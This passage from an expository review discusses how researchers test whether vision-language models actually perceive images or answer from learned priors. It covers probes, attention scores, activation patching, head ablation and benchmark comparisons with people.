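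| Model and benchmark | Activations with the image | Difference between activations with and without it | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

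The probes evidently detect something, but perhaps not reliance on memory. A model gets the mirage-like label even when it detects a sink in the picture, if it would also have mentioned one without the picture. A model that declines to answer without a picture may still guess when it has one. Each matched pair also exists because a small change of wording altered how the model behaved without the picture, so a probe could succeed by recognising wordings that make the model likely to decline, even if they don't change how the model uses a picture.

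This problem is worse for the difference probes, which have the highest scores. They subtract the activations without the image from those with it, so their input includes activations from the run without the image, which helped to determine the label. They may be detecting how a missing image affects the model. They also have little practical advantage, because anyone who has run the model with and without the image can compare the two answers directly.

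The researchers also found no signal in the vision encoder. This was inevitable for the matched pairs, because both answers in a pair concern the same picture and a typical encoder does not receive the question.

Surface wording may also explain some of the probes' accuracy. In a larger set without matched pairs, the classifier given only the words beat the linear probes in the table's first column on all three benchmarks for both models. The held-out examples came from the same benchmarks as the training examples, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on X-ray questions would work on microscope images. The Ovis results for MedXpertQA rest on only 18 matched examples.

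*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds a false picture internally and answers as though it had seen it. As evidence, the paper reports that the labels were easier to predict on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues to the answer. It calls the distinction a hypothesis and its results correlational. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the supposed false picture and seeing whether the answer changes too.

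### Attention maps

When a VLM computes the vector for its next word, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. An attention map displays these weights over the picture, showing where a head drew information from. But a token with a large weight may contribute nothing relevant, and later layers may cancel what it does contribute.

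*PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to detect objects that a model has invented. The method is based on the idea that a model inventing an object relies more on the words it has already written than on the picture. When the model names an object, the Prelim Attention Score adds up the attention weights on those earlier words and averages the total over the heads in the first layer. A high score suggests that the object is not in the picture.

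The score's AUROC averaged 85.0% across three models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of photographs, compared with 80.3% for the best rival method. The model computes these weights anyway, so the score adds almost no computation. In the laboratory's announcement, *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) describes the score as a way to detect whether output is grounded in the image and suggests that it could eventually support checks in medical imaging and remote sensing.

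A simpler explanation for much of this performance is that models tend to invent objects late in a description, when there are more earlier words to attend to. If a head spread its attention evenly over 600 image and question tokens and all the words written so far, the earlier words would receive 1.6% of the attention after ten words and 14% after a hundred, although the head treated the picture no differently. Other results in the original paper fit this explanation. In the first layer, attention to the question detected invented objects almost as well (84.7%) as attention to the earlier words (84.8%), and even attention to the marker that opens the input reached 83.5%.

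Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that across six open models, the position of a word in the description detected invented objects with an average AUROC of 79.7%, compared with 81.2% for the Prelim Attention Score. They then took objects that LLaVA-1.5-13B had mentioned late in its descriptions and either deleted the sentences before them, which moved the objects earlier in the description, or replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the objects in about the same place. By comparing the two results, they attributed about 98% of the drop in the score to position.

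The score also performed almost as well for this model when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey one and kept the original description. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier and the score's performance fell to near chance. A detector that applied the logit lens to the image vectors, by contrast, stopped working with a blank picture, as one would expect if it had been using the real one.

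Like CHAIR, these evaluations label a mentioned object as hallucinated only if it is absent from the image. So if a model mentioned a sink only because kitchens usually have them, and the pictured kitchen did have one, even a perfect detector would not flag it.

Comparing average attention to the picture can mislead for a similar reason. Attention to the picture falls as a description gets longer. In the hypothetical figures below, attention is slightly higher when the model names an object that isn't there than when it names one that is, both early and late in the description.

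| | Attention to the picture, early words | Attention to the picture, late words | Share of mentions that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 20% | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Invented objects | 22% | 12% | 20% | 14% |

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 photographs. At most positions in the descriptions, the model paid at least as much attention to the picture for invented objects as for real ones. The overall averages suggest that it paid less, because most invented objects come late, when attention to the picture is lower. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared. Wang and colleagues also found no systematic difference in the same model's middle-to-late layers, where attention to the picture peaks.

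### Activation patching

To show that an activation inside a model affected its answer, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model twice, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue from there. If the second run's answer moves towards the first run's answer, the copied activation contained something that can influence the answer.

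Lietzow and colleagues used the same picture of a blue strawberry in both runs and changed only the question, asking for its colour "here" in one run and its usual colour in the other. They measured the model's preference as the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", and calculated a restoration score for each part of the model that they patched:

R = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Suppose the preference is +3 in the source run, where the question is about strawberries in general, and −5 in the target run, where it is about the picture. After the researchers copy one head's output from the source run, the target run's preference is −1. Then

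R = (−1 − (−5)) / (3 − (−5)) = 4 / 8 = 0.5

An R of 0.5 means that the patch has moved the model's preference halfway to the source run's. A score of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and 1 that it fully reproduced the source run's preference. Counting only changed answers would miss the effect here, because the model still answers "blue" even though the odds of "blue" over "red" have fallen from about 148 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1.

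Patching can show that the pixels influenced an answer even when the model's prior would have produced the same answer without them. In this respect it resembles Le Catt's step-by-step repair to Lewis's account of seeing.

### The heads behind "red"

Lietzow and colleagues patched every attention head in five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Most heads had restoration scores near zero. The researchers singled out the heads whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average, which made up 2.5–4.8% of the heads in each model. That percentage alone is weak evidence that few heads matter, because about 4.6% of values in a normal distribution are that far from the average.

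The stronger evidence comes from component ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see whether it can still do the same thing. The researchers took the heads they had singled out that helped carry over the source run's answer, and set their outputs to zero at the position where the model writes its answer. The table shows how often the model then switched to the competing colour.

| Model | Asked for the usual colour | Asked for the colour in the picture |
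|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

The researchers disabled only nine heads in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The model then usually answered "blue" when asked what colour strawberries normally are, but it could still report the colour in the picture. So these models' answers about the picture evidently did not depend on the heads that supply colours from stored knowledge. This is good evidence of perception because it concerns how the model produced the answer as well as whether the answer was right.

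The evidence covers a narrow range of cases because the researchers used only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, and the models often failed the question about the usual colour. The researchers designed the comparison between the two questions to find parts of the model that switch between using the picture and using knowledge, rather than parts that read the picture. When they kept the question the same and compared two pictures, removing the heads they found changed 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the picture. So in at least one model, those answers also depended considerably on a small set of heads.

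Most of the work concerns colour, but the researchers repeated it on WHOOPS!, a collection of strange scenes such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found nearly all the same heads. Removing the heads identified on WHOOPS! changed 38–59% of answers from knowledge and 4–14% of answers about the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

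The same study shows that attention maps can miss differences in what information a head takes from an image. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads that stood out paid more attention to the picture when the question was about it. In PaliGemma, such heads paid about the same attention to the picture whether or not the question was about it, yet removing the selected ones had at least as large an effect. These heads drew on the same parts of the picture for both questions but took different information from them.

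### When the prior wins

The opposite error is to answer a question about the picture from what the model has learned. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched activations from a picture of a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Replacing the vectors at every token position in one layer changed the answer from the colour in the altered picture to the usual colour in 60–84% of cases, across nine models. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, while patching only the image tokens had nearly the same effect as patching every position in most of the models.

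The researchers conclude that this layer determines whether the model's answer follows the picture or the prior. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that later layers still get the colour from the image vectors. Replacing all of those vectors partway through the model is much like replacing the picture. The new vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, and the prior also favoured "yellow", so the result doesn't show how the model resolves a conflict between picture and prior.

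In the same study, patching only the last token, where the model produces its answer, changed 0–1% of answers, but Lietzow and colleagues patched that position successfully. The depth of the patch may explain the difference. Vankadaru and DuTell found that information from the picture remains at the image tokens through the first half of the network and reaches the answer position 53–74% of the way through. Patching the answer position earlier would replace a vector that doesn't yet contain much of that information.

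The route can also depend on how the question is asked. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in recognition tasks with open-ended questions, patching the text tokens never made the other picture's answer the model's top choice. When the prompt listed possible answers, patching the text tokens in the middle layers often did. A model may therefore process the same picture differently in a multiple-choice test than in conversation.

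Vankadaru and DuTell studied the conflict in eleven open models, mostly with pictures such as one of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The models' answers followed the picture in 64–82% of cases. The researchers used half the pictures to find the 20 heads in each model that contributed most to those answers, then, on the other half, replaced those heads' outputs with their averages. In seven of the eight types of model, this reversed 4–25% of the answers that had followed the picture. Disabling random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. In the eighth type, Gemma-3, the method failed to find effective heads.

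They also tried to predict a model's answer before it gave one. They used the logit lens to compare the scores for "eagle" and "parrot" at a middle layer, without training a probe. Several of their findings generalized less well to other pictures.

| Finding | Pirate-style pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The middle layer predicts the answer | AUROC of 0.80–0.83 in three LLaVA models | 0.88–0.98 on natural photographs, after correcting for a general bias towards "yes" or "no" |
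| Strengthening the 20 heads corrects some answers that followed the prior | 12–33% corrected, better than random heads in eight of nine models | Better than random heads in five of nine models on a second benchmark |
| Altering the unexpected object matters more than altering the rest | Ten of eleven models | Not on natural photographs, in the three models tested |

The prediction carried over to new photographs, but it works only when the picture and the prior support different answers. For an ordinary pirate with a parrot, both support "parrot", so the comparison cannot show which one the model followed. The prediction was also much weaker in some other models, scoring only 0.57 in Qwen2.5-VL three-quarters of the way through the layers.

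In another experiment, which does bear on ordinary correct answers, they repeated the analysis on pictures that agreed with what each model would have answered from the text alone. Information from the picture reached the answer at about the same depth as before, and disabling the top heads reduced the model's preference for the right answer by about as much. The picture was therefore contributing to answers that the model could have guessed. This rules out the simplest account, in which a model ignores the picture whenever it can guess the answer from the text, but it does not show that a different picture would have changed the answer.

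### Failing to see and failing to use

A model that calls a blue banana "yellow" may never have encoded the blue, or it may have encoded the blue and answered "yellow" anyway. Using probes and patching together can help distinguish these two cases.

| Can a probe read the detail? | Does changing it inside the model change the answer? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing to change | The model failed to encode the detail, or the probe was too simple to find it |
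| Yes | No | The model encoded the detail but did not use it for this answer |
| Yes | Yes, but the answer is still wrong | The detail had some influence and the prior had more |

The colour results mostly fit the last two rows. Counting errors are more mixed, because the probes in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* did not clearly show the true count for many of the wrong answers. In those cases, the models may have failed to count the parts at all.

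Results from altering the picture fit this distinction. Sharpening the unexpected object or increasing its contrast did not make any of the nine models Vankadaru and DuTell tested follow the picture more often, contrary to their prediction. But when they heavily blurred the whole picture and then restored only the object, the share of answers that followed the picture rose by 10 to 35 points. The models apparently failed to see a blurred eagle clearly enough, but had already encoded a sharp one and sometimes answered "parrot" anyway.

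Invented objects can also arise in both ways. Wang and colleagues covered the parts of a photograph that LLaVA-1.5-7B had attended to most when it invented an object, then had it write a new description. In about two-thirds of cases, the object disappeared. The covered parts in these cases were often blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. In the other third, the model still mentioned the object and attended to a different part of the picture. For instance, it mentioned a microwave in a kitchen because kitchens often have one. The vectors it was attending to contained the right information, since they produced the names of objects that were really there.

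Even when a middle layer of the language model holds clear visual information, the answer may not reflect it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) probed the image tokens at each layer and found that those from the best layers worked better for tasks such as outlining objects than the vectors the language model had received as input. It also found that some of the visual information in the language model makes perception worse.

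Even when a model encodes the right answer, attempts to make it give that answer have so far brought modest gains. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues pushed the activations of three models in the direction that separates altered pictures from ordinary ones, which raised accuracy on colours by at most 3.8 points. When Vankadaru and DuTell strengthened the heads that carry information from the picture, at least two-thirds of the answers that had followed the prior stayed the same. A probe can find information that the model's later layers cannot easily use, so a model with an "encoded but unused" answer was not always close to giving it.

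### Closed models

These methods require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on the leading commercial models. Vankadaru and DuTell could therefore test GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon only by changing the input. When they cropped pictures to the unexpected object, the models kept the answer supported by the picture 83–91% of the time, compared with 30–51% for random crops of the same size, so the answers depended on that object. But the test cannot show whether a commercial model that answers "parrot" failed to encode the eagle or encoded it and followed its prior.

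Outsiders can learn a little more when a company provides the probabilities of a model's words. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two detectors that used only those probabilities had average AUROCs of 70.3% and 71.9%. They were weaker than the attention scores, but in LLaVA-1.5-13B they stopped working when the picture was blank, so they did depend on the picture.

Findings from open models may not apply to closed ones. PaliGemma and Qwen2.5-VL handle the same colour question in different ways, and the method that found the important heads in most of the models failed on Gemma-3. A company could run the same experiments on its own model and publish the results, including how often the model's answer about a picture stays the same when the heads that supply stored knowledge are disabled.

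## How well do current models perceive when recall cannot help?

Even with a closed model, anyone can test perception by using a picture whose contents nobody could have predicted. Suppose someone rolls five dice of different colours, photographs them and asks a VLM for the number on each. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible answers, and nothing in the training data makes one roll likelier than another, so a model that ignored the photograph would have a 1 in 7,776 chance of getting all five right. If a model that perceives the dice gets all five right 90% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds that the model perceived them by about 7,000.

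Asking whether the dice add up to more than 17 would be a much weaker test, because exactly half of all rolls do. A correct answer would raise the odds that the model perceived the dice by a factor of only 1.8. About 15 correct answers, each about a new roll, would provide as much evidence as one correct reading of all the dice.

If the tester repeats the full reading with new rolls, the question stays the same but the right answer changes. A model that keeps succeeding must be giving different answers for different dice, so its answers depend on the dice in the way Lewis's account of seeing requires. Repeated success would show that the model perceives the colours and numbers of dice, but little about what else it perceives.

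### What else could reveal the answer

A file named "dice-42615.jpg" would reveal the roll, and so might a caption or other data sent with the picture. This matters most for models that work as agents, because they can look through files. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) includes records of models using code to answer questions about scientific images. In one, GPT-6 Astra began by listing the folder's contents and found only "image.jpg" and an empty answer file, so the file names contained no hint.

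A photograph taken after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, but its contents may still be predictable. A kitchen photographed this morning probably has a sink. An old photograph can be a good test if the question about it is new. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an article by Elorian, a company that helped build the HSS test, gives the example of a Flickr photograph of a library shelf filled with law journals. The question is whether two more white books would fit, which a caption is unlikely to mention.

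Keeping a test private prevents its questions and answers from entering later training data, so Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks. The wording of a private test can still contain clues, as the text-only chest X-ray model showed, so its designers also need to run it without the pictures.

### Evidence that models use pictures

Despite their results on missing images, Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images." They also say that not all high benchmark scores are invalid. Several kinds of test support their position.

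Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), a Chinese-language article, describes a drawing game between models. Nine models each drew 150 words or phrases as vector graphics, and other models guessed what the pictures showed. Since the pictures were new, no guesser could have memorised them. Scores on ordinary words ranged from 70 to 87. A guesser that knew the whole list but ignored the picture would have been right less than 1% of the time. All seven rival models recognised the apple that GPT-6 Astra drew with eight simple elements.

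The models may share drawing conventions, which would make it easier for them to recognise each other's pictures than a person's. But a model still has to detect the shapes in a picture to recognise a convention.

Finding things on a screen is also hard to do from memory, because the answer is a position. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a score of 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. A model could guess roughly where a menu is in a program with a familiar layout, but it would have trouble guessing the position of a small icon in a crowded window.

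The same announcement gives scores for transcribing string quartet sheet music, where 1 is a perfect transcription. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. This is weaker evidence because the quartets come from a public collection released in 2023, so a model that recognised a famous quartet from its opening bars might recall some of the remaining notes.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports on a test, tracked by the research group Epoch AI, in which models identify assembly errors in photographs of IKEA furniture. Remembering the correct design would help a model recognise an error, but assembly errors are less predictable than the design, so the model has to see in the photograph how the built piece differs. The best model was right 28% of the time in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra was right about 80% of the time in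 September 2026.

### Comparisons with people

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested visual skills that people develop early in life, such as tracing a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. They chose 22 kinds of puzzle using children's textbooks and tests of visual development, then collected similar pictures from the web. They discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. The final set has 388 questions, each with its own picture, and about two-thirds offer no answer options.

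Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. On a shorter version with 20 questions, Gemini 3 Pro did better than typical three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than six-year-olds, and most of the other leading models did worse than the three-year-olds. Twenty points is only four questions, and all the children came from one school, so these age comparisons are rough. *KidVis* (2026) tested ten other kinds of simple visual task, on which children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 and GPT-5 scored 67.33.

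Later scores on BabyVision are much higher. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7 for Kimi K3 with Python, a figure it attributes to its partner. Part of the gain may come from the tool, since code can enlarge a picture, trace a line or compare two shapes pixel by pixel. On ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual questions, Python raised Kimi K3's score from 23.0 without tools to 41.0, according to Tabbit, a site that summarises the model's technical report. Valletta Software's *Kimi K3 vs Claude Fable 5* reports a ZeroBench score of 46.0 for Claude Fable 5 with tools. These ZeroBench scores count a question as solved if any of five attempts is right, so they would be lower for a single attempt.

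A model that measures pixels with code still bases its answer on the picture, so the model and its tools together could count as perceiving it, like a person with Lewis's prosthetic eye. The score would then measure the combined system, and the same model might do much worse in a chat app without the tools.

Models now do well on many questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 elementary text and image tasks. The questions were newly written, and only about a fifth are public. In one task, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on single attempts. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires consistent success on four related versions of a task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score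 on that measure, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

These figures combine text and images, so they aren't vision scores. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested, and longer reasoning helped far less with them than with errors on text. The selection of questions may have affected that share, because an original question was included only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong. The picture questions are therefore ones that were difficult for those models.

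On one spatial test, the best model now scores about as well as people. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models receive about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draw a floor plan. The score mainly reflects whether the plan connects the right rooms, with 0 for a random plan and 1 for a perfect one. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both scored 0.586, but the tie is approximate because the people attempted only 12 of the 50 apartments.

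Some of that score may come from general patterns in how apartments are laid out. A bathroom often opens onto a hallway, and the models could keep notes on common layouts from one apartment to the next. A random plan is therefore too easy a baseline. Comparing each score with the score of a typical plan for an apartment with the same rooms would show more clearly how much the photographs contributed.

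People remain far ahead of models on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Guo and colleagues gave its questions to 20 people, who were right 93.1% of the time, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The test did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best current model may score higher.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 49.7%, Gemini 3 Pro | 85.7%, Kimi K3 with Python | 94.1% |
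| Furniture assembly errors | 28%, best model in November 2025 | About 80%, GPT-6 Astra | – |
| Locating items in screenshots | 76.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.7%, GPT-6 Astra | – |
| Floor plans from photographs | 0.362, GPT-5.5 | 0.586, Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6%, GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% |

All of these gains came within about a year. BabyVision's questions are public, so memorization could explain some of the rise on that test, but it is less likely to explain such large gains on so many different tests.

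### Perception varies by task

An average score hides large differences between visual tasks. The table shows some of the BabyVision results from January 2026.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Choosing the view of a 3D structure from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Counting identical patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% |
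| Finding the one that differs | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding two that are the same | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connecting lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Each kind of question has about 18 examples on average, so one answer can change a score by five or six points. Even so, scores vary too much between kinds to describe these models as simply good or bad at seeing. Gemini 3 Pro did well on one task involving lines and very badly on another. Counting results were also much better for flat patterns than for stacked blocks, some of which are hidden.

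Reading is among current models' stronger skills. Kimi K3 scored 84.8% on CharXiv's chart questions without tools, according to Tabbit. Models also do well at naming the colours of single objects, as the small open models did with the blue strawberries. Combining the two skills can be harder. One question by Kelly and colleagues asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign (green, yellow, white, blue and blue), and models from several companies got it wrong. A model could read every word on the sign and still fail, because it also has to find each third letter and match it to its colour.

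Models still have difficulty judging size and direction. Guo and colleagues classified the models' errors and found that misjudging size or fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about what an object could be used for or whether something was feasible. Misjudging which way something was facing caused 42% of the failures on questions about what would happen next.

It is harder to tell whether models perceive medical images worse than ordinary ones. After Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, the models' accuracy on the remaining questions differed greatly between subjects.

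| Model | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 67.1% | 41.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.2% | 39.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.8% | 52.3% | 23.2% |

These results are consistent with the researchers' warning that good perception of ordinary photographs may not carry over to medical images. But the questions also require specialist knowledge, so a person with excellent eyesight and no training in biology would do badly on MicroVQA too. B-Clean's way of selecting questions may also lower scores more in one subject than in another.

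Newer models can extract precise information from at least some scientific images. In VIALS-AA, models may use code and image tools, and a task counts as solved only if all three attempts succeed. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 64% of the 161 tasks and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded at least once on about three-quarters of the tasks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded all three times on only 45%.

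### Failing without recalling anything

A model can fail these tests by not detecting a feature, even when no memory suggests a wrong answer. One VIALS-AA task uses an image of a gel, in which the height of each protein spot depends on the protein's molecular weight. The model had to find spot 22 and estimate its weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and correctly estimated 40–50 kilodaltons by looking at it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer by measuring, calculating about 48.7 kilodaltons for the faint spot and 53 for the printed label "22" beside it.

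Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times during the task and answered 50–70. Artificial Analysis suggests that the model based this range on the label instead of the spot, since it circled the label and cited it in its answer. The model used the picture but picked out the wrong part of it.

BabyVision reports a similar case. A tangle of lines connects a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the apple core's line leads to the green one. Gemini 3 Pro followed the wrong line at a crossing and matched the apple core to the blue bin. Food waste goes in a green bin in many places, so general knowledge would have favoured the right answer.

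Chen and colleagues propose that models fail such puzzles because they turn shapes into words, which lose the exact curve of a line or the outline of a piece. They base this partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not show how a model reached its answer. Their experiment with image generators doesn't clearly support the explanation either. These systems could draw the solution on the picture, but none solved any mazes, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30% by answering in words. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the models differed and the questions were somewhat different, but being able to draw the answer evidently wasn't enough to fix the problem.

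Shared mistakes are harder to interpret. In one of Elorian's examples, a striped flag is flying towards the camera. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that the wind was blowing from right to left, on all three attempts. They may have relied on how flags usually appear in pictures, or all missed the same depth cue. Mirroring the photograph would help tell these explanations apart. If the models then answered "left to right", something in the picture would be determining their answer, although they had misread it. If they still answered "right to left", a fixed expectation would be more likely.

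Memory is a better explanation for some errors in the drawing game. On scenes that reverse what people expect, no model scored above 34. Most guesses about a mouse chasing a cat were wrong, and Huxiu reports that guessers defaulted to the usual answer when a picture was slightly unclear. But the models that drew the pictures were subject to the same expectations. If one of them drew a cat chasing a mouse, a guesser that gave that answer described the picture correctly. Someone would have to check the drawings to find out which model made the mistake.
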